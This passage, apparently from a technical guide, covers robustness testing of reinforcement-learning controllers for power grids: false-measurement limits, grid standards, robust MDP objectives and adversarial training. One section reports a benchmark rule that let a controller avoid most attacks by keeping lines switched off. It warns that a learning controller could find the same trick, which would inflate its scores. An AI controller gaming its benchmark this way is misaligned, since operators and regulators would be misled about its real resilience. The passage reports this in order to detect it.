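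In an invented example, a line carries 400 megawatts and has a meter at each end, each with a normal error of 4 megawatts. The example leaves out line losses and random noise. If an attacker lowers one reading by 10 percent, the meters show 400 and 360. The best estimate is 380, each residual is 20 megawatts, and $J = 25 + 25 = 50$. With two readings and one unknown, the alarm threshold is 6.6, so the test easily detects the attack. The largest error on one meter that would pass the test is about 15 megawatts, or 3.6 percent.

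If the attacker lowers both readings to 360, the residuals are zero and the test passes. It would also pass if both meters showed 200. On a real grid, readings from neighbouring lines and substations would contradict the false pair, so the attacker would have to alter those to match. The residual test therefore limits how much the readings disagree without directly limiting the size of their errors.

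Some studies of grid controllers let an adversary change each measurement by up to 10 percent. They take the figure from *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), which raises the concern that small changes in input data can produce drastically different control decisions. The limit is meant to keep errors small enough to go unnoticed. In the two-meter example, though, 10 percent is too high for an attacker who controls one meter and too low for one who controls both. A percentage limit is also too tight at low flows. On a line carrying 5 megawatts, it allows an error of half a megawatt, well below the meter's ordinary noise.

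The band is wide enough that a line at 105 percent loading can appear as 94.5 percent, just under the usual 95 percent threshold for action. The false reading of 80 percent in the earlier example would fall outside the band.

A better-founded perturbation set builds the residual test in. If the attacker can reach the meters in a set $R$, and $\tau$ is the alarm threshold, then the permitted false readings $\hat{z}$ are

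$$B(z) = \{\hat{z} : \hat{z}_i = z_i \text{ for } i \notin R, \;\; \min_x J(x;\hat{z}) \le \tau\}$$

This takes more work than a fixed band, because the adversary has to run a state estimator. It also assumes that the tampering happens before the estimator. If somebody alters the data between the estimator and the controller, the residual test does not check the false values, and the specification needs a different justification for its limit. A team should therefore find out which data its controller reads.

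### Attacks that no controller could survive

A policy-gradient method raises the probability of actions whose return is above the average for the state and lowers the probability of those below it. If every available action leads to the same blackout with the same score, none is above or below average, so the method learns little from the simulated months that end this way.

Researchers often deal with this by weakening the adversary. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a controller on a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines. They let the adversary attack only about one line in six, at most once every 50 steps, or a little over four hours. They also found that losing certain lines caused an immediate blackout, so they removed those lines from the adversary's options.

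Removing these lines from the simulated attacks is a sensible way to get training started, but the robustness scores then leave out some of the most dangerous lines on the grid. A reader who sees that the controller survives most attacks could easily miss this. The list of removed lines belongs under "Deliberate omissions" in the template, and an operator would probably find it at least as useful as the score.

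Whether losing a line causes an immediate blackout can also depend on how the grid was arranged beforehand. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this. It describes a controller, designed by hand rather than trained, that entered a 2026 competition in which some outages were announced in advance. When an outage was due within an hour, the controller simulated losing the line immediately. If the simulation ended in failure or left any line at 130 percent loading or more, the controller rearranged the grid before the outage. It kept the grid running through 706 of 764 simulated weeks with this feature and 689 without it. It completed 23 weeks only with the feature and 6 only without it.

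An attacker gives no such notice, so the controller would have to hold the safer arrangement all the time, which perhaps has drawbacks. Still, a controller that prepares may withstand the loss of a line that would make a purely reactive one fail. If training leaves out the loss of that line, it no longer rewards the controller for preparing for it.

It makes sense to separate these cases before deleting anything. For each line, the team can take a sample of grid states and search for a sequence of actions, including actions before the line is lost, that keeps the grid running. If the search finds one, the line should stay in the specification, even if early training has to leave it out. If a town has only one line, no search will find such a sequence, and the remedy is to build another line. For some other lines, the search will find no sequence but won't prove that none exists. The team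 should list these separately instead of calling them unsolvable.

Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues note that worst-case attacks can make it impossible to satisfy every operating limit, which prevents a controller from learning. They therefore penalize violations of line and voltage limits instead of forbidding them. A controller that holds the worst overload to 10 percent then scores better than one that lets it reach 40 percent, so it can still learn to reduce violations. The tradeoff is that a controller can score well even when the grid exceeds its limits.

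### A rule that cancelled the attacks

Sometimes a controller scores well under attack because few attacks happen. Krame Kadurha and colleagues found that a rule in their competition's simulator made this possible. They used the rule and reported its effect.

The simulated grid had 186 lines, of which the adversary could attack 22, divided among three regions. Each region had a hidden schedule, with attacks about 32 hours apart on average. When an attack came due, the adversary picked one of the region's attackable lines, favouring heavily loaded ones. But if any attackable line in the region was already out of service, the simulator cancelled the attack and left the countdown at zero, so the next attack came due at the following step. While the line remained out, the simulator cancelled one attack per step until the schedule was empty.

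The controller therefore kept one attackable line per region switched off. The designers chose these lines in advance, looking for ones whose disconnection put the least stress on the rest of the grid and did not leave part of it dependent on a single attackable line. The controller switched them off whenever forecast loading was at or below 95 percent, without simulating whether this was safe at that moment.

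| Over 764 simulated weeks | Opening the chosen lines | Not opening them |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that took place | 62 | 2,378 |
| Weeks completed | 706 | 679 |

With the lines open, an attack occurred about once every 12 simulated weeks, so the 92 percent completion rate is close to a rate measured without attacks. Krame Kadurha and colleagues write that the attack counts measure exposure, "not how well the controller withstands an attack". They add that an attacker who could choose another line might exploit the loss of redundancy. Even in the simulator, opening the lines sometimes hurt. The controller completed 60 weeks only with the lines open, but it completed 33 others only when it did not open them.

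The right-hand column does not fully test resistance either, because the controller in those runs still followed a second rule. This rule usually stopped it from reconnecting a line if that was the region's only attackable line out of service. After a first successful attack, the lost line would tend to stay out and block further attacks in that region. The count fits this explanation, since 2,378 attacks over 764 weeks is about three per week, or one per region, while the schedules allowed for about 16 per week. A controller that promptly restored its lines would probably have faced many more attacks than either version did.

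In this benchmark, a controller that only reconnected lines did worse than one that did nothing. It completed 92 weeks rather than 152 and faced 3,513 attacks rather than 1,226, because each reconnection made the line's region attackable again. Restoring a lost line is normally good practice, so this result is a reason to check whether the benchmark matches the real system.

This controller's designers wrote the tactic down, so anyone can find it. A learning controller could discover the same tactic through trial and error, but it would then be encoded in the parameters of a neural network, and the team might notice only that the controller tended to keep certain lines open. Counting the attacks that actually took place and publishing the count beside every score would expose the problem with little effort. A stronger check is to change the attack rule, for example by letting the adversary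 pick another line when its first choice is unavailable, and run the same controller again. If its score falls sharply, much of the original score depended on the old rule.

### What planning standards and the law require

On a real grid, switching off three lines to avoid attacks would reduce the safety margin. The weakened grid would still have to meet the N-1 criterion, which requires it to keep operating after the loss of any single component.

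North American planners work from a more detailed list. The planning standard TPL-001, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), sorts the losses they must study into categories:

| Category | Event |
|---|---|
| P0 | No loss |
| P1 | Loss of one generator, line, transformer, shunt device or pole of a direct-current link |
| P2 | A line opening without a fault, or a fault in a busbar or breaker |
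| P3 | Loss of a generator, then of another component after operators have adjusted the grid |
| P4 | A fault with a breaker that sticks |
| P5 | A fault with a failure in the protection equipment |
| P6 | Two other components lost in turn, with time to adjust in between |
| P7 | Two circuits on the same towers, or both poles of a direct-current link |
| Extreme events | For example, loss of a whole substation, or of two generating stations |

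An adversary that disconnects a single line covers part of P1. Training could extend next to P3 and P6, because a controller that acts every five minutes could respond usefully between the two losses. The 2016 Kyiv attack resembles an extreme event, and the standard lists a successful cyberattack as one possible cause of losing two generating stations. Planners don't have to show that the grid would survive an extreme event, but if their study finds a cascade, they must evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful. The standard covers grid planning, not control software, but a training team can still compare its specification with the standard's list of events.

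Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and resilient to outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. The AI-specific attacks it lists include inputs designed to cause mistakes and tampering with training data. Tests with single-line outages are relevant to the requirement on faults, but they provide no evidence about resilience to false measurements or corrupted training data.

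The Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. Its preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure can function without. A controller that prevents overloads could well qualify, while one that only lowers running costs may not. These requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as electricity supply. The current consolidated law is therefore a more reliable source for the deadline than the 2024 text.

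Under Article 15, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but the article lists no attacks and sets no pass mark. If regulators rely on benchmark scores, a rule that cancels attacks could help an untested controller pass as robust.

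## Choosing what the controller should optimise

After writing its specification, a team must decide how to combine a controller's results under all the permitted attacks and faults into one number to maximise. This choice can change which controller comes out best, even when everyone agrees on the individual results.

### Two ways to run the same grid

A dispatch is a plan for how much each generator produces. In an invented example, an operator has two for tomorrow. The economic dispatch uses the cheapest generators and loads one line heavily. It pays 100 if the line stays in service and −900 if it fails. The secure dispatch uses dearer generators and pays 80, or 60 if the line fails. The chance $p$ of a failure is somewhere between 0.001 and 0.03, and nobody knows where. The expected payoffs are

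$$\text{economic: } 100 - 1000p \qquad\qquad \text{secure: } 80 - 20p$$

The two are equal at $p = 20/980$, or about 0.020. The price of security is the average payoff the operator gives up by choosing the secure dispatch.

| Chance of failure | Economic | Secure | Price of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.0 | 80.0 | 19.0 |
| 0.0155 (midpoint) | 84.5 | 79.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.03 | 70.0 | 79.4 | −9.4 |

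Security costs 19 a day at the low end, but its cost is negative at the high end because the secure dispatch is better even on average.

### Five objectives

**Average return.** If the operator treats every value of $p$ in the range as equally likely, the average chance of failure is 0.0155 and the economic dispatch has the highest average return. Training for this objective is called domain randomisation. The simulator draws new conditions for each episode from a chosen distribution, so ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise the average without modification. But somebody has to supply the distribution, and a controller with a good average return can still have rare, disastrous failures.

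**Worst case.** The operator compares the dispatches at the most damaging value of $p$, which is 0.03 for both. The secure dispatch scores 79.4 and the other scores 70. This method requires only a range for $p$. It assumes that the adversary chooses the probability of a failure. If an attacker could cause the failure outright, the secure dispatch would score 60 and the other −900.

**Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. With $p = 0.0155$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the worst 5 percent of days consists of 1.55 percentage points of failure days and 3.45 of ordinary ones. The economic dispatch scores $(1.55 \times (-900) + 3.45 \times 100)/5 = -210$, and the secure one scores 73.8. CVaR gives disasters more weight without letting the single most extreme case decide the score. The ranking still depends on the assumed failure probability. At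 $p = 0.001$ the economic dispatch scores slightly higher, at 80 against 79.6.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that CVaR equals the worst expected result an adversary can cause by multiplying the probability of any whole course of events by up to $1/\alpha$. In the example, the adversary raises the chance of failure from 0.0155 to $20 \times 0.0155 = 0.31$, and the expected result is again $100 - 1000 \times 0.31 = -210$. CVaR therefore offers some protection against errors in the estimated probabilities as well as against bad luck.

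**Regret.** The regret of a policy is its shortfall against the policy that would have been best had the true conditions been known:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \Big[ \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', P) - J(\pi, P) \Big]$$

Here $J(\pi, P)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under transition probabilities $P$. The largest regret is 9.4 for the economic dispatch, at $p = 0.03$, and 19.0 for the secure dispatch, at $p = 0.001$, so minimising the largest regret favours the economic dispatch. Choosing the economic dispatch at random on about 67 percent of days, and the secure dispatch on the rest, reduces the largest regret to 6.3.

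Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, argue for regret because a low worst-case return can mean either that the policy is poor or that the conditions are hard for every policy. The unsurvivable attacks discussed earlier can give every controller the same worst-case score. Regret under such an attack is zero, so the comparison depends on cases where the controller's choice makes a difference.

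**A weighted mix.** The operator can also maximise a weighted sum of the average and worst-case results, with weight $w$ on the average and $1-w$ on the worst case. At equal weights, the secure dispatch scores 79.5 and the economic dispatch 77.3. The economic dispatch scores higher once $w$ exceeds 0.66. The weighting makes the tradeoff explicit, but someone has to justify the choice of $w$. Grand-Clément describes a related "soft-robust" approach, in which the adversary can depart from the nominal probabilities but is penalised for doing so.

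| Objective | Economic | Secure | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the range | 84.5 | 79.7 | Economic |
| Worst case over the range | 70.0 | 79.4 | Secure |
| Worst 5 percent of days, at $p = 0.0155$ | −210 | 73.8 | Secure |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 9.4 | 19.0 | Economic |
| Equal mix of average and worst case | 77.3 | 79.5 | Secure |

### The robust Markov decision process

A grid controller makes thousands of linked decisions, so the worst case has to cover whole sequences of events. A robust Markov decision process is an ordinary one with the single set of transition probabilities $P$ replaced by the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$. The goal is the policy with the best worst-case return:

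$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, P)$$

Checking every policy against every $P$ is hopeless for all but tiny problems. Dynamic programming avoids this by working out the value $v(s)$ of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The robust Bellman equation does this with an adversary present:

$$v(s) = \max_{\pi(\cdot \mid s)} \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

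The bracket contains the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The adversary chooses the probabilities that minimise the bracket's average, and the controller chooses the action, or mix of actions, that maximises this minimum. The solution method starts from any guess for $v$ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ about 460 passes are enough to reduce it to 1 percent of its initial size.

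The equation takes a separate minimum in every state. For its solution to be the true worst case, all those minima have to be possible together, and rectangularity guarantees this. It comes in two forms. A set is sa-rectangular if the adversary chooses independently for every pair of state and action, and s-rectangular if it chooses independently for every state but may face limits that link the actions within one:

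$$\text{sa-rectangular: } \mathcal{U} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{U}_{s,a} \qquad\qquad \text{s-rectangular: } \mathcal{U} = \prod_{s} \mathcal{U}_{s}$$

The product signs mean that the set contains every combination of the individual choices. In both forms, a harmful choice by the adversary in one state does not limit its choices in any other.

Suppose a controller can send surplus flow over line A or line B, and the adversary can cut one of them. In the sa-rectangular model, the adversary can cut whichever line the controller uses, so both actions fail. In the s-rectangular model, the adversary must commit to one line for that state, so a controller that picks a line at random with equal probability succeeds half the time. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, note that s-rectangular sets are less conservative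 for this reason, but that every optimal policy may have to randomise. Grid operators may not welcome a controller that acts at random. Randomising also helps only if the attacker commits before seeing which line the controller picked, so the choice of model depends on the order of events in the specification.

Ho and colleagues report methods for several common s-rectangular sets that are often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving the ordinary problem. These methods need a list of all the states, and a large grid has too many to list. Training a neural network against a simulated adversary approximates the same calculation but does not guarantee that the adversary has found the true minimum.

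### What happens without rectangularity

For a general uncertainty set, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Grand-Clément shows this by converting a puzzle into such a computation. The puzzle asks whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return to the start. A fast method for finding the worst case would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that even approximating the worst-case return is NP-hard.

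Researchers have looked for less pessimistic uncertainty sets that still keep the problem easy to solve. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the two rectangular forms are the only ones that work with the robust Bellman equation for every possible reward. One well-known alternative builds all the transition probabilities from a few shared factors, such as the weather. It works with the equation if the reward does not depend on the next state, but then every policy has the same worst-case return as under a larger, rectangular set, so the shared factors do not make the answer less pessimistic.

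The other objectives also have computational problems. Engelen and colleagues show that checking whether a policy's regret is below a given limit is hard even when the set is sa-rectangular. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that the usual dynamic programming principle fails for CVaR. Chow and colleagues get around this by adding the current risk level to the state, so the controller becomes more or less cautious as events unfold.

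A simpler fix is to apply CVaR separately at each step, which gives an sa-rectangular problem but is much more pessimistic. With a daily failure chance of 0.001 and $\alpha = 0.05$, stepwise CVaR lets the adversary multiply the probability of failures on two particular days of a week, and no others, by about 360, while CVaR over the whole week limits the factor to 20.

### Seven bad days in a row

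Suppose the operator faces the dispatch problem on seven consecutive days. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose $p = 0.03$ every day, for $7 \times 0.03 = 0.21$ expected failures in the week. If the operator's records show that the chance of failure can reach 0.03 on a bad day but averages no more than 0.0155 over a week, the worst case falls to $7 \times 0.0155 \approx 0.11$ expected failures. This smaller set of allowed probabilities is not rectangular, because a high chance on one day limits how high it can be on the others.

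| Worst case over the week | Expected failures | Economic | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 every day | 0.21 | 490 | 556 |
| Weekly average at most 0.0155 | 0.11 | 592 | 558 |

The cap reverses the decision, so it needs good evidence. If the line has a cracked insulator that nobody has noticed, the chance could well be 0.03 every day, and 0.21 would then be the right figure.

### Limiting repeated bad luck

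Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, limit how many times the system can depart from its nominal behaviour. In their adaptive model, the adversary can do so at no more than $D$ steps, and the controller sees each departure after it happens. The number $d$ of departures still available becomes part of the state. Write $q_t(s,d,a,P)$ for the expected return from step $t$ onwards if the controller takes action $a$, the probabilities for this step are $P$, and $d$ departures remain afterwards. While $d$ is at least 1,

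$$v_t(s,d) = \max_a \min\Big\{ q_t(s,d,a,P_0),\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}_s} q_t(s,d-1,a,P) \Big\}$$

The adversary either keeps the nominal probabilities $P_0$ and saves its budget, or uses one of its allowed departures to replace them with worse ones. Once the budget is gone, it must use $P_0$. The problem is again easy to solve by working backwards, with $D+1$ copies of each state. In the non-adaptive model, the adversary fixes its choices in advance and the controller never sees them. The general problem is then NP-hard.

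Mannor and colleagues also give a formula for choosing $D$. If departures are independent and their expected total is $m$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the number that occurs is no more than

$$m + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln(1/\delta)\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + \frac{18\,m}{\ln(1/\delta)}}\right)$$

For a 30-day month with a 0.03 chance of failure each day, $m = 0.9$. At 99 percent confidence the formula gives 5.7, so a budget of five failures is enough, whereas a rectangular set would allow 30.

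One test of the idea used a simulated shop that orders stock for 100 days. The shop usually has about ten customers a day, but on occasional rush days 20 arrive at once. With a budget close to the expected number of rushes, the policy earned about as much as one that was given the rush frequency. Policies that planned for no rushes or for one every day did worse.

The assumption that failures are independent is the weakest one on a grid. The first two lines lost in the June 2024 blackout failed in the same extreme heat, and a coordinated attack is designed to cause several failures together. A budget based on independent failures would be too small for either case. The controller also has to detect each departure. It can detect a lost line, but it may fail to detect a small change in how the equipment responds.

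Gradual changes such as wear call for a different limit. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, describe the system by a vector of physical parameters $\psi$, such as the mass and length of a pendulum, and limit how far it can move in one step:

$$\|\psi_{t+1} - \psi_t\| \le L$$

If parameters can change only gradually, the pendulum's rod can lose mass slowly, but it can't be heavy at one moment and light at the next. Controllers were trained for five simulated robots, each with three uncertain parameters. Scores are scaled so that ordinary training gets 0 and a standard worst-case method gets 1. The time-constrained scores below come from the same worst-case method with the limit on change added, using a controller that did not see the parameters.

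| Training | Worst case, slowly changing parameters | Worst case, fixed parameters | Average, fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-constrained | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Standard worst case | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As expected, domain randomisation beat standard worst-case training on average but lost to it in the worst fixed conditions. Time-constrained training did much better than standard worst-case training on average and about as well in the worst fixed conditions. The result for the worst conditions is uncertain because scores varied widely between training runs. On the four-legged robot, for example, time-constrained training scored −0.06 in those conditions, no better than ordinary training. The limit also only partly fits grids, because it can describe a valve that is wearing out but not a line outage, which changes the system in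 a single step.

When the unknown conditions stay fixed, a controller can sometimes learn them. Grand-Clément gives an example in which one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the controller isn't told which. The best policy without memory chooses between them with equal probability at every step. A policy with memory needs to do this only once, because the result shows which action to use from then on. At $\gamma = 0.9$, memory raises the worst-case return from 2.4 to 4.3. If the adversary could swap the actions' effects at every step, that memory would be useless.

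Engelen and colleagues propose preparing a small portfolio of policies and choosing among them as evidence comes in. In their example, an actuator slips by an unknown amount between 0 and 1, and there are nine possible calibrations. Regret is 1/4 with the best single calibration, 1/16 with a portfolio of three, and 1/64 with a portfolio of five. These figures assume that the controller always picks the right member of the portfolio. This is plausible for a slipping actuator, because every command provides evidence about the slip. In the dispatch example, a failure comes only once in 33 to 1,000 days, so the operator could wait years to learn which policy to use.

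### Is the worst case the right objective for infrastructure?

Worst-case objectives make the most sense against deliberate attackers, because attacks have no stable probability to average over. They also help with very rare faults. If a line fails about once every 1,000 days, ten years of records contain about four failures, which is too few to estimate the rate well. A worst-case objective needs only an upper limit on that rate. It also provides a clear guarantee. Grand-Clément shows that if the uncertainty set has a 95 percent chance of containing the true probabilities, the policy has at least a 95 percent chance of achieving its calculated worst-case return or better.

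Grid operators already accept this reasoning to some extent, since the N-1 criterion covers the loss of any single component, however unlikely. If the −900 in the example stands for a cascade, the criterion rules out the economic dispatch even at $p = 0.001$, unless the operators have a remedy that works in time.

The main argument against the secure dispatch is its cost. Over a year at $p = 0.001$, it gives up about 7,300 on days when the line holds and saves about 350 on days when the line fails. Customers would pay the difference for as long as the policy ran. The operator might prevent more blackouts by spending that money on cutting back trees or adding a second line.

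The worst case also depends heavily on the set's limits. With an upper limit of 0.03, the secure dispatch has the better worst case, but with a limit of 0.02 the economic dispatch does, by 80 to 79.6. The records usually provide the least evidence about these extreme values.

Planners weigh probability and cost, mostly when they decide which events a grid must survive. The North American planning standard, for example, does not require a grid to survive extreme events, presumably because that would cost far more than customers would accept.

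A training team could sensibly do the same by using likelihood and severity to decide which faults belong in the set, requiring the controller to avoid a cascade under all of them, and choosing the cheapest on average among the controllers that pass. For attacks, it would set the limits by what an attacker could reach. The best choice of dispatch depends heavily on how severe the outcome is. If losing the line led to a payoff of −50 instead of −900, the economic dispatch would have the higher expected payoff at every $p$ in the range. Optimising only for the worst possible outcome would still lead to the secure dispatch, which would give up 20 on every day that the line held.

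## Training against false measurements

False measurements are easy to simulate but hard to train against. A robust Markov decision process assumes that the controller observes the true state and that only the dynamics are uncertain. Some of its most useful guarantees no longer hold when the observed state is false.

### A controller that sees the wrong state

The perturbation set $B(s)$ belongs to a model that Zhang and colleagues call a state-adversarial Markov decision process: the controller acts on a false state $\hat{s}$ from $B(s)$, while the system moves on from the true state $s$. The worst-case value of a fixed policy satisfies

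$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\big]$$

Repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the solution. A fixed controller is part of the adversary's environment, so finding the most damaging false states is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with the reward's sign reversed. A worst adversary therefore always exists and never needs to randomise.

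Improving the policy is harder because the controller can no longer choose its action in each state separately. Whatever it does on seeing $\hat{s}$, it also does in every true state that the adversary can disguise as $\hat{s}$.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states in a ring. The controller can stay where it is or move to the next state. It earns a reward of 1 for moving out of state 1 and for each step it stays in state 2 or 3. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary can show the controller any state in place of the true one.

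| Policy | Value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in 1, stay in 2 and 3 (no adversary) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy, worst adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay or move by coin flip | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

The adversary defeats the first policy by showing state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 otherwise, so the controller always picks the wrong action. The coin flip doesn't depend on what the controller sees, so the adversary can't influence it, and it earns the reward half the time. Randomising can therefore help. Of the eight policies that don't randomise, six earn nothing from any state.

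No fixed rule for choosing actions from observations is best from all three starting states. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, the controller has to stay whatever it observes, so it never leaves state 1 if it starts there. If it sometimes moves when it observes state 1, the adversary can report state 1 while the controller is in state 2 or 3 and cause it to leave. The team therefore has to decide how much weight to give each starting state. If all three are equally likely, always staying earns an average of 67, which is more than the coin flip earns, but the coin flip earns more from state 1.

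Real perturbation sets are much smaller than this one, but the same conflict appears near a threshold. If a loading sensor can be wrong by 0.05, a reading of 0.95 could mean a true loading of 0.90, where a grid controller should probably do nothing, or 1.00, where it should act. A controller with only that reading has to respond the same way to both.

### A bound that guarantees little

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return the adversary can take away:

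$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\big] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

$V$ is the value without an adversary, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities, so a distance of 0.01 means that 1 percentage point of probability has moved from some actions to others.

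At $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is $19{,}802\,R_{\max}$, so for a change of 0.01 the bound on the loss is $198\,R_{\max}$. Every return lies between $-100\,R_{\max}$ and $100\,R_{\max}$, so no controller could lose more than $200\,R_{\max}$ even without the bound. If rewards are never negative, the largest possible loss is $100\,R_{\max}$, and the bound is uninformative once the change exceeds about 0.005.

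Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct the constant to $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is slightly worse, because the original derivation omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in one term. A change of 0.01 then permits a loss of exactly 200. However, their version uses the average change over the states the controller visits, which is easier to keep small than the largest change in any state.

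The bound is this loose because small differences add up over many steps. A 1 percent chance of a different action at each step gives a 63 percent chance of at least one different action over 100 steps, and the bound has to cover systems in which one wrong action ruins every step after it. The bound is a good reason to make a policy less sensitive to its input, but a team can't use it to promise any level of performance.

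### Penalising sensitivity

The method that Zhang and colleagues built on this idea adds a penalty to the ordinary PPO loss. For a controller that chooses continuous actions, such as generator outputs, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(r_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(r_t, 1-\delta, 1+\delta)\, A_t\big)\Big] + \frac{\kappa}{2} \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \big(\mu_\theta(\hat{s}) - \mu_\theta(s)\big)^{\!\top} C^{-1} \big(\mu_\theta(\hat{s}) - \mu_\theta(s)\big)$$

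The first term comes from PPO. The ratio $r_t$ (not a reward here) is the probability of the chosen action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The advantage $A_t$ is how much better that action was than the policy's average. Clipping the ratio to within $\delta$ of 1 removes the incentive for large updates.

The second term is the smoothness penalty. $\mu_\theta(s)$ is the average action in state $s$, and $C$ describes how widely the policy's actions scatter around that average. For each visited state, the maximum selects the permitted false state that moves the average action furthest. Suppose the average order is 50 megawatts with the true readings and 30 with the worst false ones, and the scatter has a standard deviation of 10. That state then adds $\kappa \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(20/10)^2 = 2\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the penalty's weight.

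Finding the maximum takes some care. A search that starts from the true state has no slope to follow, because the difference is zero there and grows in every direction. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or use convex relaxation, which replaces the network's curved parts with simple limits and calculates an upper bound on the maximum. (The same calculation can certify limits on individual actions.)

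Discrete choices, such as switching actions, need a different penalty, which applies when a false state could raise another action's estimated value above that of the preferred action. In the video game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range lowered an ordinary controller's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. A controller trained with the penalty still scored 21 under the same changes.

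The weight $\kappa$ is hard to set because a controller can always reduce the penalty by responding less to its measurements, including the accurate ones. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* reports a nominal return of 1,436 at the largest weight on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, compared with 3,705 at a better-chosen weight.

### Training the adversary too

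A more direct approach is to attack the controller while it learns. Early attempts had poor results. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the training steps on Hopper, the nominal return fell from 3,168 to 174. Their adversary chose the false state with the lowest estimated value. That value is a poor guide to harm, because the harm depends on the action the controller takes in the true state when it is shown the false one.

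*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* replaces such rules with an adversary that learns. Its method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), works as follows:

1. Start with two neural networks, a controller and an adversary.
2. Freeze the adversary and run the simulator. At each step, the adversary reads the true state and proposes a change, and the program trims the result to fit $B(s)$. The controller acts on the false state.
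3. Update the controller by PPO, using the false states, its actions and its rewards.
4. Freeze the controller and run the simulator again, recording the true states, the adversary's changes and the controller's rewards with the sign reversed.
5. Update the adversary by PPO, then return to step 2.

Step 3 has to use the false states, because giving the controller's networks the true states during training made the results worse. The adversary does not need the controller's internal parameters, so it also works as a black-box attack. Against an ordinary controller for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the strongest earlier attack reduced the return to 489, while the learned adversary reduced it to −660 by making the robot run backwards.

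ATLA needs a second set of simulator runs for the adversary, and the adversary must learn one output for every measurement. Later methods are designed to reduce the extra simulator runs, the number of outputs the adversary must learn, or both.

**PA-AD**, from 2022, splits the adversary into two parts. A learned "director" picks a target action for the controller, and a gradient calculation finds the permitted false state that brings the controller closest to that action. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the director chooses 8 numbers instead of 111. The reduction could be larger on a grid, where a controller may read thousands of measurements. The gradient calculation needs white-box access, which is available during training. PA-ATLA alternates between training the controller and training this adversary.

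**WocaR**, also from 2022, has no separate adversary. It trains a network $\underline{Q}$ to estimate each action's worst-case value, using the target

$$y_t = r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma \min_{\hat{a} \in A_{\text{adv}}(s_{t+1})} \underline{Q}(s_{t+1}, \hat{a})$$

$A_{\text{adv}}$ contains every action that a permitted false state could cause the policy to take. Convex relaxation finds this set without further simulation. The policy then learns to prefer actions with high worst-case values.

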